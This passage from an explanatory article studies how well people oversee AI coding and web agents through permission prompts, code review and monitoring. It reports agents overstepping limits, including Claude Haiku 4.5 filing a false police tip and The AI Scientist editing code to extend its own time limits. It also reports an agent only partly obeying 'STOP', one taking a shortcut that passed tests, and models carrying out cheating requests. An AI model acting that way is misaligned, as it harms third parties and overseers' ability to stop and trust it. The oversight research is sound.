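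Many users may be clicking through reflexively, as Anthropic concludes from the 97% approval rate, but that rate alone is poor evidence of it. If few proposed actions are harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, assuming that neither refuses a harmless one.

| Harmful actions per 1,000 prompts | Approval rate, perfect reviewer | Approval rate, reviewer who catches 13.6% |
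|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 93.2% |

If 3% of prompts were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Someone who refused 3% at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate and almost no control.

The approval rate does set an upper limit on how much people catch:

catch rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ share of prompts that are harmful

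If 10% of prompts were harmful, users who refused 3% of prompts could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. If only 1% were harmful, they could catch all of them, so the refusal rate wouldn't show whether they missed any. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so 1% is likely closer to the truth.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. It shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan just to get a better one, and plans may need improvement far more often than commands need blocking. The sessions without prompts are more informative, because users can't refuse an action they are never asked about. But some of those users may have put the agent in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. In the practitioner survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in such an environment.

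### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people miss a harmful action. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

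Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
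| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If all the commands were equally harmful, the testers' real control was 0.136 compared with an agent that nobody checks. Compared with an agent that already has the classifier, it was about 0.05, because the testers would have stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the late group may include more people who click through prompts quickly, which would explain part of the drop.

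Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognising danger. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers were generally as likely to refuse, the 17% early in a session would indicate some ability to recognise danger, but the 5% after 50 prompts would be only slightly better than refusing at random.

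### How far the result applies

Testers in an artificial environment had little to lose, which may have made them careless. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), a paper on security warnings, describes a banking experiment in which two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. If having something at stake also halved the misses in Anthropic's study, developers would still approve about 43% of dangerous commands.

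Other features of the study may have made the testers look better than ordinary users. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. An agent that goes too far while trying to help is likely to propose something that looks more reasonable. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those that match a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

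It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. The article's text calls them professional testers, while a chart from Anthropic calls them paid developers. Some may have read the command but not understood the danger. The study recorded only whether people approved, so it can't separate this failure of judgement from a failure of attention.

Anthropic published the results to justify making the classifier the default in Claude Code. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the comparison itself, an independent replication would be valuable. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if they read those few requests more carefully than the testers read theirs.

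Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, that would explain part of the difference.

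Anthropic did not ask the testers how much in control they felt, so the study cannot show whether the 910 who approved a dangerous command believed they were in control. Some may have known they weren't reading what they approved.

In the practitioner survey, 47.7% say they read requests carefully. If that share is typical, and careful readers recognise a clearly dangerous command, testers should have refused nearly half of the commands, but they refused far fewer. This is only a rough comparison between what people believe about their behaviour and what they do, because the survey and the experiment involved different people. Some practitioners also recognise that their attention has slipped, as 33.6% say they have become less careful about requests over time.

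### Habituation in older research on warnings

Before AI agents existed, researchers studied how people respond less to browser and operating system warnings after seeing them repeatedly, which they call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain that people form a mental model of a warning the first time they see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. When a new warning looks similar, they respond to the remembered one and pay less attention to what is on the screen.

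People can start getting used to warnings almost immediately. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Vance and colleagues followed people over five working days with brain scans and eye tracking. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. In their three-week field experiment, people also heeded warnings less and less when installing apps on their phones. In both of their experiments, warnings that kept changing their appearance lost less of their effect.

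The earlier experiment most like Anthropic's study is the third one by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. Participants answered the same pop-up many times while one of its fields contained nothing useful. The field then changed to include information they needed to answer correctly. According to Vance and colleagues, only 14% of people noticed the change straight away. That this is close to Anthropic's 13.6% is a coincidence, since the tasks were quite different, but in both studies a long run of routine prompts came before one that mattered.

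A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how often people saw the pop-up. When they saw it more often, the share who immediately noticed the change fell to a third. An agent that asks about every file edit may therefore weaken the user's response to the one prompt that matters.

Habituation could explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer commands later in a session, but so could tiredness or a reasonable change in expectations. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often prompts are harmful and then sees 50 harmless ones. A standard rule for estimating from such a record puts the chance that the next prompt is harmful at

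1 ÷ (50 + 2) ≈ 1.9%

Whether it's worth reading every prompt at those odds depends on how much harm a mistake could do. At 16 seconds each, reading 1,000 prompts takes about four and a half hours. That is worthwhile if one of them would erase a customer database, but not if it would only delete a scratch file. Someone who skims after weighing the time against the possible harm might describe their control quite accurately if asked.

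An attacker could exploit any of these causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### When harmful prompts are common

People caught more in two smaller experiments in which harmful or unwanted actions came up often. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 of whom used a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Yan's experiment included 34 people who answered a prompt for every action during a simulated day with an AI assistant. None worked in the software industry. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading private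 messages, went beyond them.

| | Harmful or unrequested | Share refused | Share of other actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | 94.1% |

Frequent problems may have kept people alert, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The two smaller experiments had short sessions, so people had little time to habituate. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which is easier to judge than a shell command. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they would be in most real work. They recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur.

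Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake either. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found the call helpful. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, the share of unrequested actions they refused rises from 59.7% to 67.6%.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a second group of 20 saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done so far. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55% for the group with the conventional prompt, but their median decision took 38.6 seconds instead of 16.3. Some of the unsafe approvals with the conventional prompt therefore happened because it left out information, and reading it more carefully would not have prevented them.

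The volunteers also rated their confidence in each decision. Hossain and colleagues scored these ratings by the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The group with the conventional prompt scored 0.210. Since they were right 68.3% of the time, they would have scored 0.217 by reporting 68.3% confidence every time, so their confidence hardly distinguished their correct decisions from their wrong ones. An overseer who can't tell which approvals were mistakes has little basis for judging how much harm she stops, though confidence in a decision is not the same as feeling in control.

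After the simulated day, Yan asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they felt in control. Of these participants, 34 had answered every prompt, 44 had seen only the actions that an automatic reviewer passed on to them, and 35 had first set rules for kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules could allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, and people mostly chose to require a prompt.

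The three groups blocked about 60%, 54% and 40% of the unrequested actions. All three still rated their control highly, and the ratings from the group that set rules did not differ reliably from those of either other group. Before the task, people in the group that set rules had said which kinds of action the assistant should never take, but they approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions of those kinds. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the particular case.

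These results fit the idea that being asked makes people feel in control regardless of how many actions they stop. But the experiment measured felt control with one question in three groups of 34 to 44 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three groups also made many decisions themselves, and without a group that received no prompts, we can't tell how much the prompts contributed to the ratings. The group averages also don't show whether the people who blocked the most unrequested actions felt most in control.

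## Watching an agent run and reviewing its finished work

An overseer who doesn't approve every action can still watch the agent work and check what it delivers. To test how well people check, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave participants code with planted faults in *Looks Fine to Me*, and recorded whether they fixed the faults and how confident they felt afterwards. The repairs are evidence about how much control participants had, but their confidence is only a proxy for how much they felt they had, because the researchers didn't ask them that.

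### Faults that pass the checks

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks, such as adding up the charges on members' accounts. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. They could submit a task only after the code passed automatic checks, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

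In two of the six tasks, the agent's first attempt was correct. In two others, the attempt had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the attempt passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. In the accounts task, for example, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a task about merging overlapping classes in the same room, it also merged classes that ran back to back.

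The silent-defect tasks produced 71 usable results, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them. Without a person, the agent would have delivered all 71 defects, so if the defects were equally harmful, participants' real control over them was about 0.39. That figure doesn't count any correct code participants broke. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

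### Where 43 defects got through

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each attempt got.

| Step | Attempts that got this far | Defects missed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 | 6 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
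| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 |

In two more attempts, participants fixed the defect without a targeted check, at least once by reading the code. That brings the total to 28.

Participants rarely skipped checking, but their checks were often too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own work. Even a sensible test could miss the defect. In the accounts task, the agent's code would have passed a test with a cancelled charge but failed one with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, where it gave a total of $50 instead of zero. Five times, participants had evidence like this in front of them and didn't realise what it meant.

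The rates for these steps multiply, as they do for any chain of oversight. If participants had done some extra checking in the six attempts that had none, and the later steps had gone as well as in the other 65, the main route would have fixed 26/65 of the defects, or 40%, instead of 26/71, or 37%. If every extra check had been relevant, the figure would have been

65/71 × 26/40 ≈ 60%

So telling overseers to check more would probably help much less than telling them what could be wrong. Programming skill may help for the same reason. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

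Alertness may also matter. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correctly completed task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. An obvious mistake might make people more careful only on the next task, but those 11 attempts came from six people, which is too few to rely on.

### Why thoroughness was more informative than confidence

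Confidence was nearly the same whether or not participants had fixed the defect. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their results before the second round did not reliably make their confidence more accurate. In the room task, only one of 12 people fixed the defect, yet the group's average confidence was 4.08.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Comparing ratings from the same person helped distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Ten rated that task higher, four rated both the same and one rated it lower.

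Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because people use the same scale differently. Here is an invented example:

| | Routine task | More careful task |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | 4 minutes, rated 4 | 8 minutes, rated 5 |
| Second developer | 8 minutes, rated 2 | 12 minutes, rated 3 |

Each developer gives a higher rating when they spend longer on a task. But a manager comparing their ratings would conclude that the first developer is more thorough, even though she spends less time on each task.

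Thoroughness may be easier to judge than correctness because people can remember what they did. To judge whether code is correct, they have to allow for faults they haven't found. Someone who tests the wrong thing sees every test pass, just as they would if the code were right. Alternatively, finding a defect may have made participants feel they had been thorough, since they rated their thoroughness after each task. The paper also makes the within-person comparison only for thoroughness, so confidence might have looked somewhat more informative if analysed the same way.

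Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but these sensors did little to distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the difference was reversed. None of the watch's measures reliably separated the two outcomes, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

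Time was a better guide to whether participants had found the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though the longer time includes making the repair. They weren't typing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, and probably spent some of that time reading and thinking. Time without typing would still be a poor warning sign in everyday work, because an overseer who isn't typing may be doing something else; one person interviewed for the same paper, for example, scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

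The 39% success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It ranged from 8% for the room task to 75% for the accounts task. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, which may have kept people more alert than they would be with a reliable agent. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious. All the tasks were much shorter than many jobs developers now give to agents.

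People can be confident in a result without feeling in control of it. A participant could trust the agent and feel sure that the code was right, yet believe that they had contributed nothing. The experiment does show that people can check an agent's work, miss a fault and remain confident that there isn't one.

### Checking the tests instead of the code

To reduce the work of review, people can check AI-written tests or assertions instead of the code itself. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks a stated rule. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can tell good assertions from bad ones. They showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, all with an AI-written assertion. About half of the assertions were wrong.

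One function in the set checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. An AI-written assertion for it ignores pairs of equal numbers, so the assertion raises an error for a list containing 3 twice, even though the function correctly returns true. The mistake is easy to miss because the assertion closely resembles the function's description.

Programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether their judgement was right or wrong. They took an average of 123 seconds to spot a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

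Explanations didn't help overall. Some assertions came with a comment that left out one of their conditions. People were more confident with these comments than with no comment (an average of 4.25 versus 3.99), but less accurate than with comments that matched the assertion exactly. An agent's partial summary of its work might likewise make an overseer more confident without making her better at finding faults.

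If a developer reads only the assertions and accepts half of the wrong ones, she can prevent at most about half of the faults that depend on them. This limit is rough because Kaufman and colleagues used single functions and assertions from older models. Today's models may write fewer wrong assertions, but people might then look less carefully for the ones that remain.

Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a passing test suite as proof that the agent had done the job, instead of reading the code. Others skimmed the agent's summaries or the function names in its code. Some also trusted an agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, which is reasonable only if the two tend to make different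 mistakes.

These shortcuts save a lot of work, because an agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again. One interviewee still read and approved every line. A developer who relied on passing tests instead would have missed every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because those defects all passed the checks.

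In the interviews, several developers also said they had little control over how an agent worked, including one who otherwise gave detailed accounts of planning with it. So people who use shortcuts don't always feel in control. The interviews can't show whether these developers were right, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers.

### A correct answer from a faulty method

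Reviewing only an agent's result can miss a faulty method when the result happens to be correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test.

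Suppose three flies move at 10, 14 and 18 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 14, and an agent that looks only at the middle fly also reports 14. If the third fly moves at 27 instead, the average is 17, but the agent still reports 14. Someone who checked only the first answer would be justifiably confident in it, with no reason to expect the second to be wrong.

The researchers discovered the shortcut by reviewing how the agent had worked. Such reviews can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents asked to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, far longer than most people would spend on such a question.

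A well-chosen check can be much quicker. The laboratory's lead researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong with the data. But the plot can look normal even when the agent has matched each movement to the wrong video frame. This happens when the agent passes data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. The researcher needs to know about that error to look for it.

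Passi and Singh distinguish between steering an agent before a run, monitoring it during the run, and auditing its finished work. The laboratory could have steered the agent by telling it to average each fly separately, which would have prevented this shortcut. But instructions can rule out only the mistakes that someone has thought of. The team also worried that if it spelled out the whole method, it would no longer be testing whether the agent could work one out.

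In their view, overseers need knowledge of the agent, a clear view of its actions, control over its behaviour and the chance to intervene in time. They argue that companies too often let overseers intervene without giving them the information they need to do it well. The argument fits the 23 attempts in which people checked an agent's code but didn't know what to look for. Passi worked on both the argument and the interviews with developers, so the two aren't independent.

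### Watching an agent use the web

When OpenAI introduced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", partly because they could interrupt the agent at any point. Passi and Singh object that a pause button is useful only if people can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on websites designed to manipulate their users with tricks such as pre-ticked consent boxes or claims that a product was about to sell out. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight others. They watched recordings of Operator and could let it continue, pause it or abandon the task.

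Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, apparently including the ties. Across the tasks, the avoidance rate averaged 85% for supervisors and 72% for people working alone.

Those figures don't show how much control the supervisors had, because that depends on what the agent would have done without them. In an earlier part of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and had stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. On those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, so they had some, but limited, influence when Operator left the decision to them. If no one had answered, Operator would have waited, so supervisors reduced harm only in comparison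 with an agent that never asks.

Supervision may also have narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but the interviews suggest a possible cause. Several people looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said they "did not even see other ones". Eight described switching between Operator's written plan and its actions on the page, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

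Participants also described a loss of control. They were happy for Operator to fill in forms but wanted to choose products themselves, and they disliked Operator picking one of several suitable options without asking. This evidence comes from interviews, since the study had no scale for rating how much control people felt. The feeling was accurate, because people watching a recording could stop Operator but not tell it to choose something else.

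### Seeing a hazard and failing to act

Older research on driving shows that paying attention isn't always enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers in three test-track experiments supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag.

The researchers had explained the system's limits to drivers and told them they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. If the automated car would have hit it every time without them, the drivers' real control was 1 − 21/76, or 0.72. The researchers concluded that drivers must also understand that they need to act. Someone who expects the car to brake can watch the obstacle approach and wait for the car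 to stop.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a similar delay in a driving simulator. Drivers who supervised automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than those who drove manually, which left them closer to a collision. The time taken to look at a hazard differed reliably between supervised and manual driving in only one situation, and the researchers suspect that difference was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have come mainly after drivers saw the hazard.

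Someone overseeing an AI agent could make the same mistake. She might see the agent prepare to delete a folder and assume it has checked the contents. Eye tracking would show that she looked at the right line, even though she had not yet decided that it needed her attention. The comparison has limits, because a driver has seconds to react and knows what a collision looks like. An overseer may have more time but much less idea of what the harm will be.

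### Finding out too late

An overseer can't stop an action that she learns about afterwards. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that these included sending police a false murder tip and filing visa forms. The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

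The model found a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, dated July 18, claiming to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Philadelphia police complained of an "unacceptable" two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The spam filtering, rather than Anthropic's oversight, limited the harm.

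How much a delay reduces real control depends on whether the harm continues. Suppose an agent would submit one false form a day for 60 days, and every form does equal harm. An overseer who stops it after a certain delay has

real control = 1 − (delay ÷ 60 days)

Her control is 0.98 if she stops the agent after one day, 0.5 after 30 days and zero after 60. Other harms grow faster, like the file corruption that reached one Claude Code user's backups. If the agent submits only one form, stopping it a day later prevents nothing, though she may be able to withdraw the form before anyone acts on it.

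Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This gives it more control over future tests but cannot undo the earlier actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster safeguard, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was meant to have web access, so the classifier might not have stopped the false tip.

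Even an overseer who notices a problem in time depends on the agent to obey. When the user in Yan's collection typed "STOP", the agent only partly obeyed. Passi and Singh describe a different problem with The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. Its testers had set time limits to stop long experiments, but when experiments ran over, the system tried to change the code to give itself more time.

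Correcting an agent can also be harder than stopping it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that giving an agent the right context during a run doesn't get it back on track, so the developer stops the agent, rewrites the prompt and starts again. That works well if the agent has only drafted code, but restarting won't recall an email the agent has already sent.

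## What people do differently when they feel in control

A gap between felt and real control does harm mainly by changing what people do. Overseers who feel in control may hand over more work or accept more risk. Those who feel little connection to an outcome may care less how an agent reaches it. The experiments on these effects mostly measure behaviour, and only some also ask people how much control they felt.

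### Accepting a machine that one can adjust

People often reject a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own are larger. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 participants predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most had to choose between their own forecasts and those of a model that missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

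A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. The last column of the table shows the largest possible reduction in the model's average error, which would require every adjustment to be as large as permitted and in the right direction.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Maximum reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 11% |
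| 5 percentiles | 71% | 29% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 57% |

People were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts only slightly as when they could adjust them much more. Unlike placebo settings, the adjustments did change the result, but people who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control, but not necessarily more of it. They infer this from people's choices, not from ratings of how much control they felt.

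Accepting the model helped the participants because it forecast better than they did. In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who could freely adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them unchanged, but they ended up with worse forecasts.

An overseer who can edit an agent's plan may accept the agent more readily for the same reason. The option to adjust another person's forecasts also made people more willing to use them (41% instead of 21%), so the effect isn't specific to algorithms. But whether an overseer benefits from accepting an agent depends on how good it is and how bad its worst mistakes are. Participants lost only part of a small bonus when a forecast was poor, but an agent can do more damage, for example by deleting the billing settings.

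### Disclosing more when asked for permission

Control over one step can also make people less careful about the next. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, invited 132 students to answer 40 questions for a new campus networking site. Students could skip any question. One group learned that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. Random publication halved the risk of exposure, yet students in that group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the other group. A second experiment with 200 students showed the same pattern, and students reported feeling less control when publication was random.

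A random draw also adds uncertainty, which could explain the students' caution even if control played no role. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, concludes from an online field experiment that uncertainty about risk drives seemingly inconsistent privacy choices.

In their third experiment, which avoids this problem, Brandimarte and colleagues asked 134 students ten questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. In one group, answering a question automatically gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Other students gave permission by ticking a box, either once for all their answers or separately for each question. Compared with the first group, the share of answers that students gave and released was about 25 percentage points higher with one box and 36 points higher with a box for each question. Everyone in a fourth group agreed when asked to let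 the researchers also publish their gender, age and country of birth, which makes people much easier to identify.

The reason the boxes had this effect is less clear. When the researchers adjusted for how worried students said they were about privacy, the difference shrank only from 36 points to 30, so reduced worry accounts for about a sixth of it. Students may also have taken the request for permission as a sign that giving it was normal.

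Brandimarte and colleagues distinguish control over releasing information from control over who sees it and what they do with it. The boxes gave students more control over release but none over later use. Deciding whether an agent may read her inbox likewise doesn't give an overseer control over what it does with the messages. If the result carries over, asking her about each folder separately could lead her to grant access to more of them. But unlike the students, she also has a reason to allow access, since the agent may need the files to do its job.

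### How much extra risk oversight can offset

Brandimarte and colleagues compare their result to drivers who take more risks because they are wearing a seat belt. The same trade-off applies to agents. If harm grows in proportion to the amount of work,

harm = amount of work × harm per task without oversight × (1 − real control)

If an overseer hands over more than 1 ÷ (1 − real control) times the original amount of work, the work will therefore cause more harm than the original amount would have caused unsupervised. The overseer in the earlier example had real control of 0.15, so the limit is 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18 times the original amount.

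If an overseer believes that her control is 0.8, she will set the limit at five times the original unsupervised work. If her control is actually 0.15, that much work would cause 5 × 0.85 = 4.25 times the harm of the original. The extra work may still be worth it, but she would be weighing its benefits against less than a quarter of the actual harm.

### Setting a goal and leaving the method open

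People who feel too little authorship may behave badly in a different way. Giving an order weakens the sense of agency, which might make it easier to let someone else cheat. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested delegation to machines with a die-rolling task. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

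| Who reported the rolls | What the participant decided | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Each report | 95% |
| Program following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Program learning from examples | Which of three sets of reports to train it on | About 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Where to set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

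A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same percentages among those who did.

The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been classed as honest 14% of the time. However, the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

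Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to state it. They also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the experiments don't establish that people cheated because they felt less like the author of the result. People who used the dial still had a lot of real control, since its setting determined how much the program inflated the total.

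Most people instruct AI agents in writing, and written instructions produced less cheating than the dial did. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task, about 25% asked for some dishonesty, with no reliable difference between instructions for a machine and for a person. In a similar experiment on tax, people intended to declare 82.9% of their income when instructing a machine and 85.0% when instructing a human agent. But a written instruction can also state a goal without saying how to reach it. A developer who tells an agent to "get the tests to pass" leaves it free to weaken the tests, and she may prefer not to ask how it succeeded.

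The AI agent may not refuse either. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while the language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so current agents may respond differently.

Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where members of a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on what people have to gain, since cheating on a die roll benefits one person, whereas everyone in the group game loses if too few people contribute.

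### Regretting an action that went well

Some people respond to a loss of control by limiting what they let an agent do. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where users accept the quality of an agent's work but wish it had asked before acting. When OpenClaw emailed a professor without showing a preview, all 20 students commented that it had not asked first, and 18 said they wanted a preview. Eight were also surprised that it had saved the schedule they asked for as a file.

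After the session, nine of the 20 students said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. Using an agent only for low-risk tasks reduces the harm it can do, but users lose useful work if it would have done the other tasks well.

The evidence for regret comes from comments that the researchers sorted into themes, not from a scale. All the students did the tasks in the same order, using a version of the agent without previews. The study recorded what students said they would do but didn't follow up to check whether they did it.

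### Correcting the wrong agent

After a bad result, an overseer may try to regain control by changing the wrong thing. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between defence and attack. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack.

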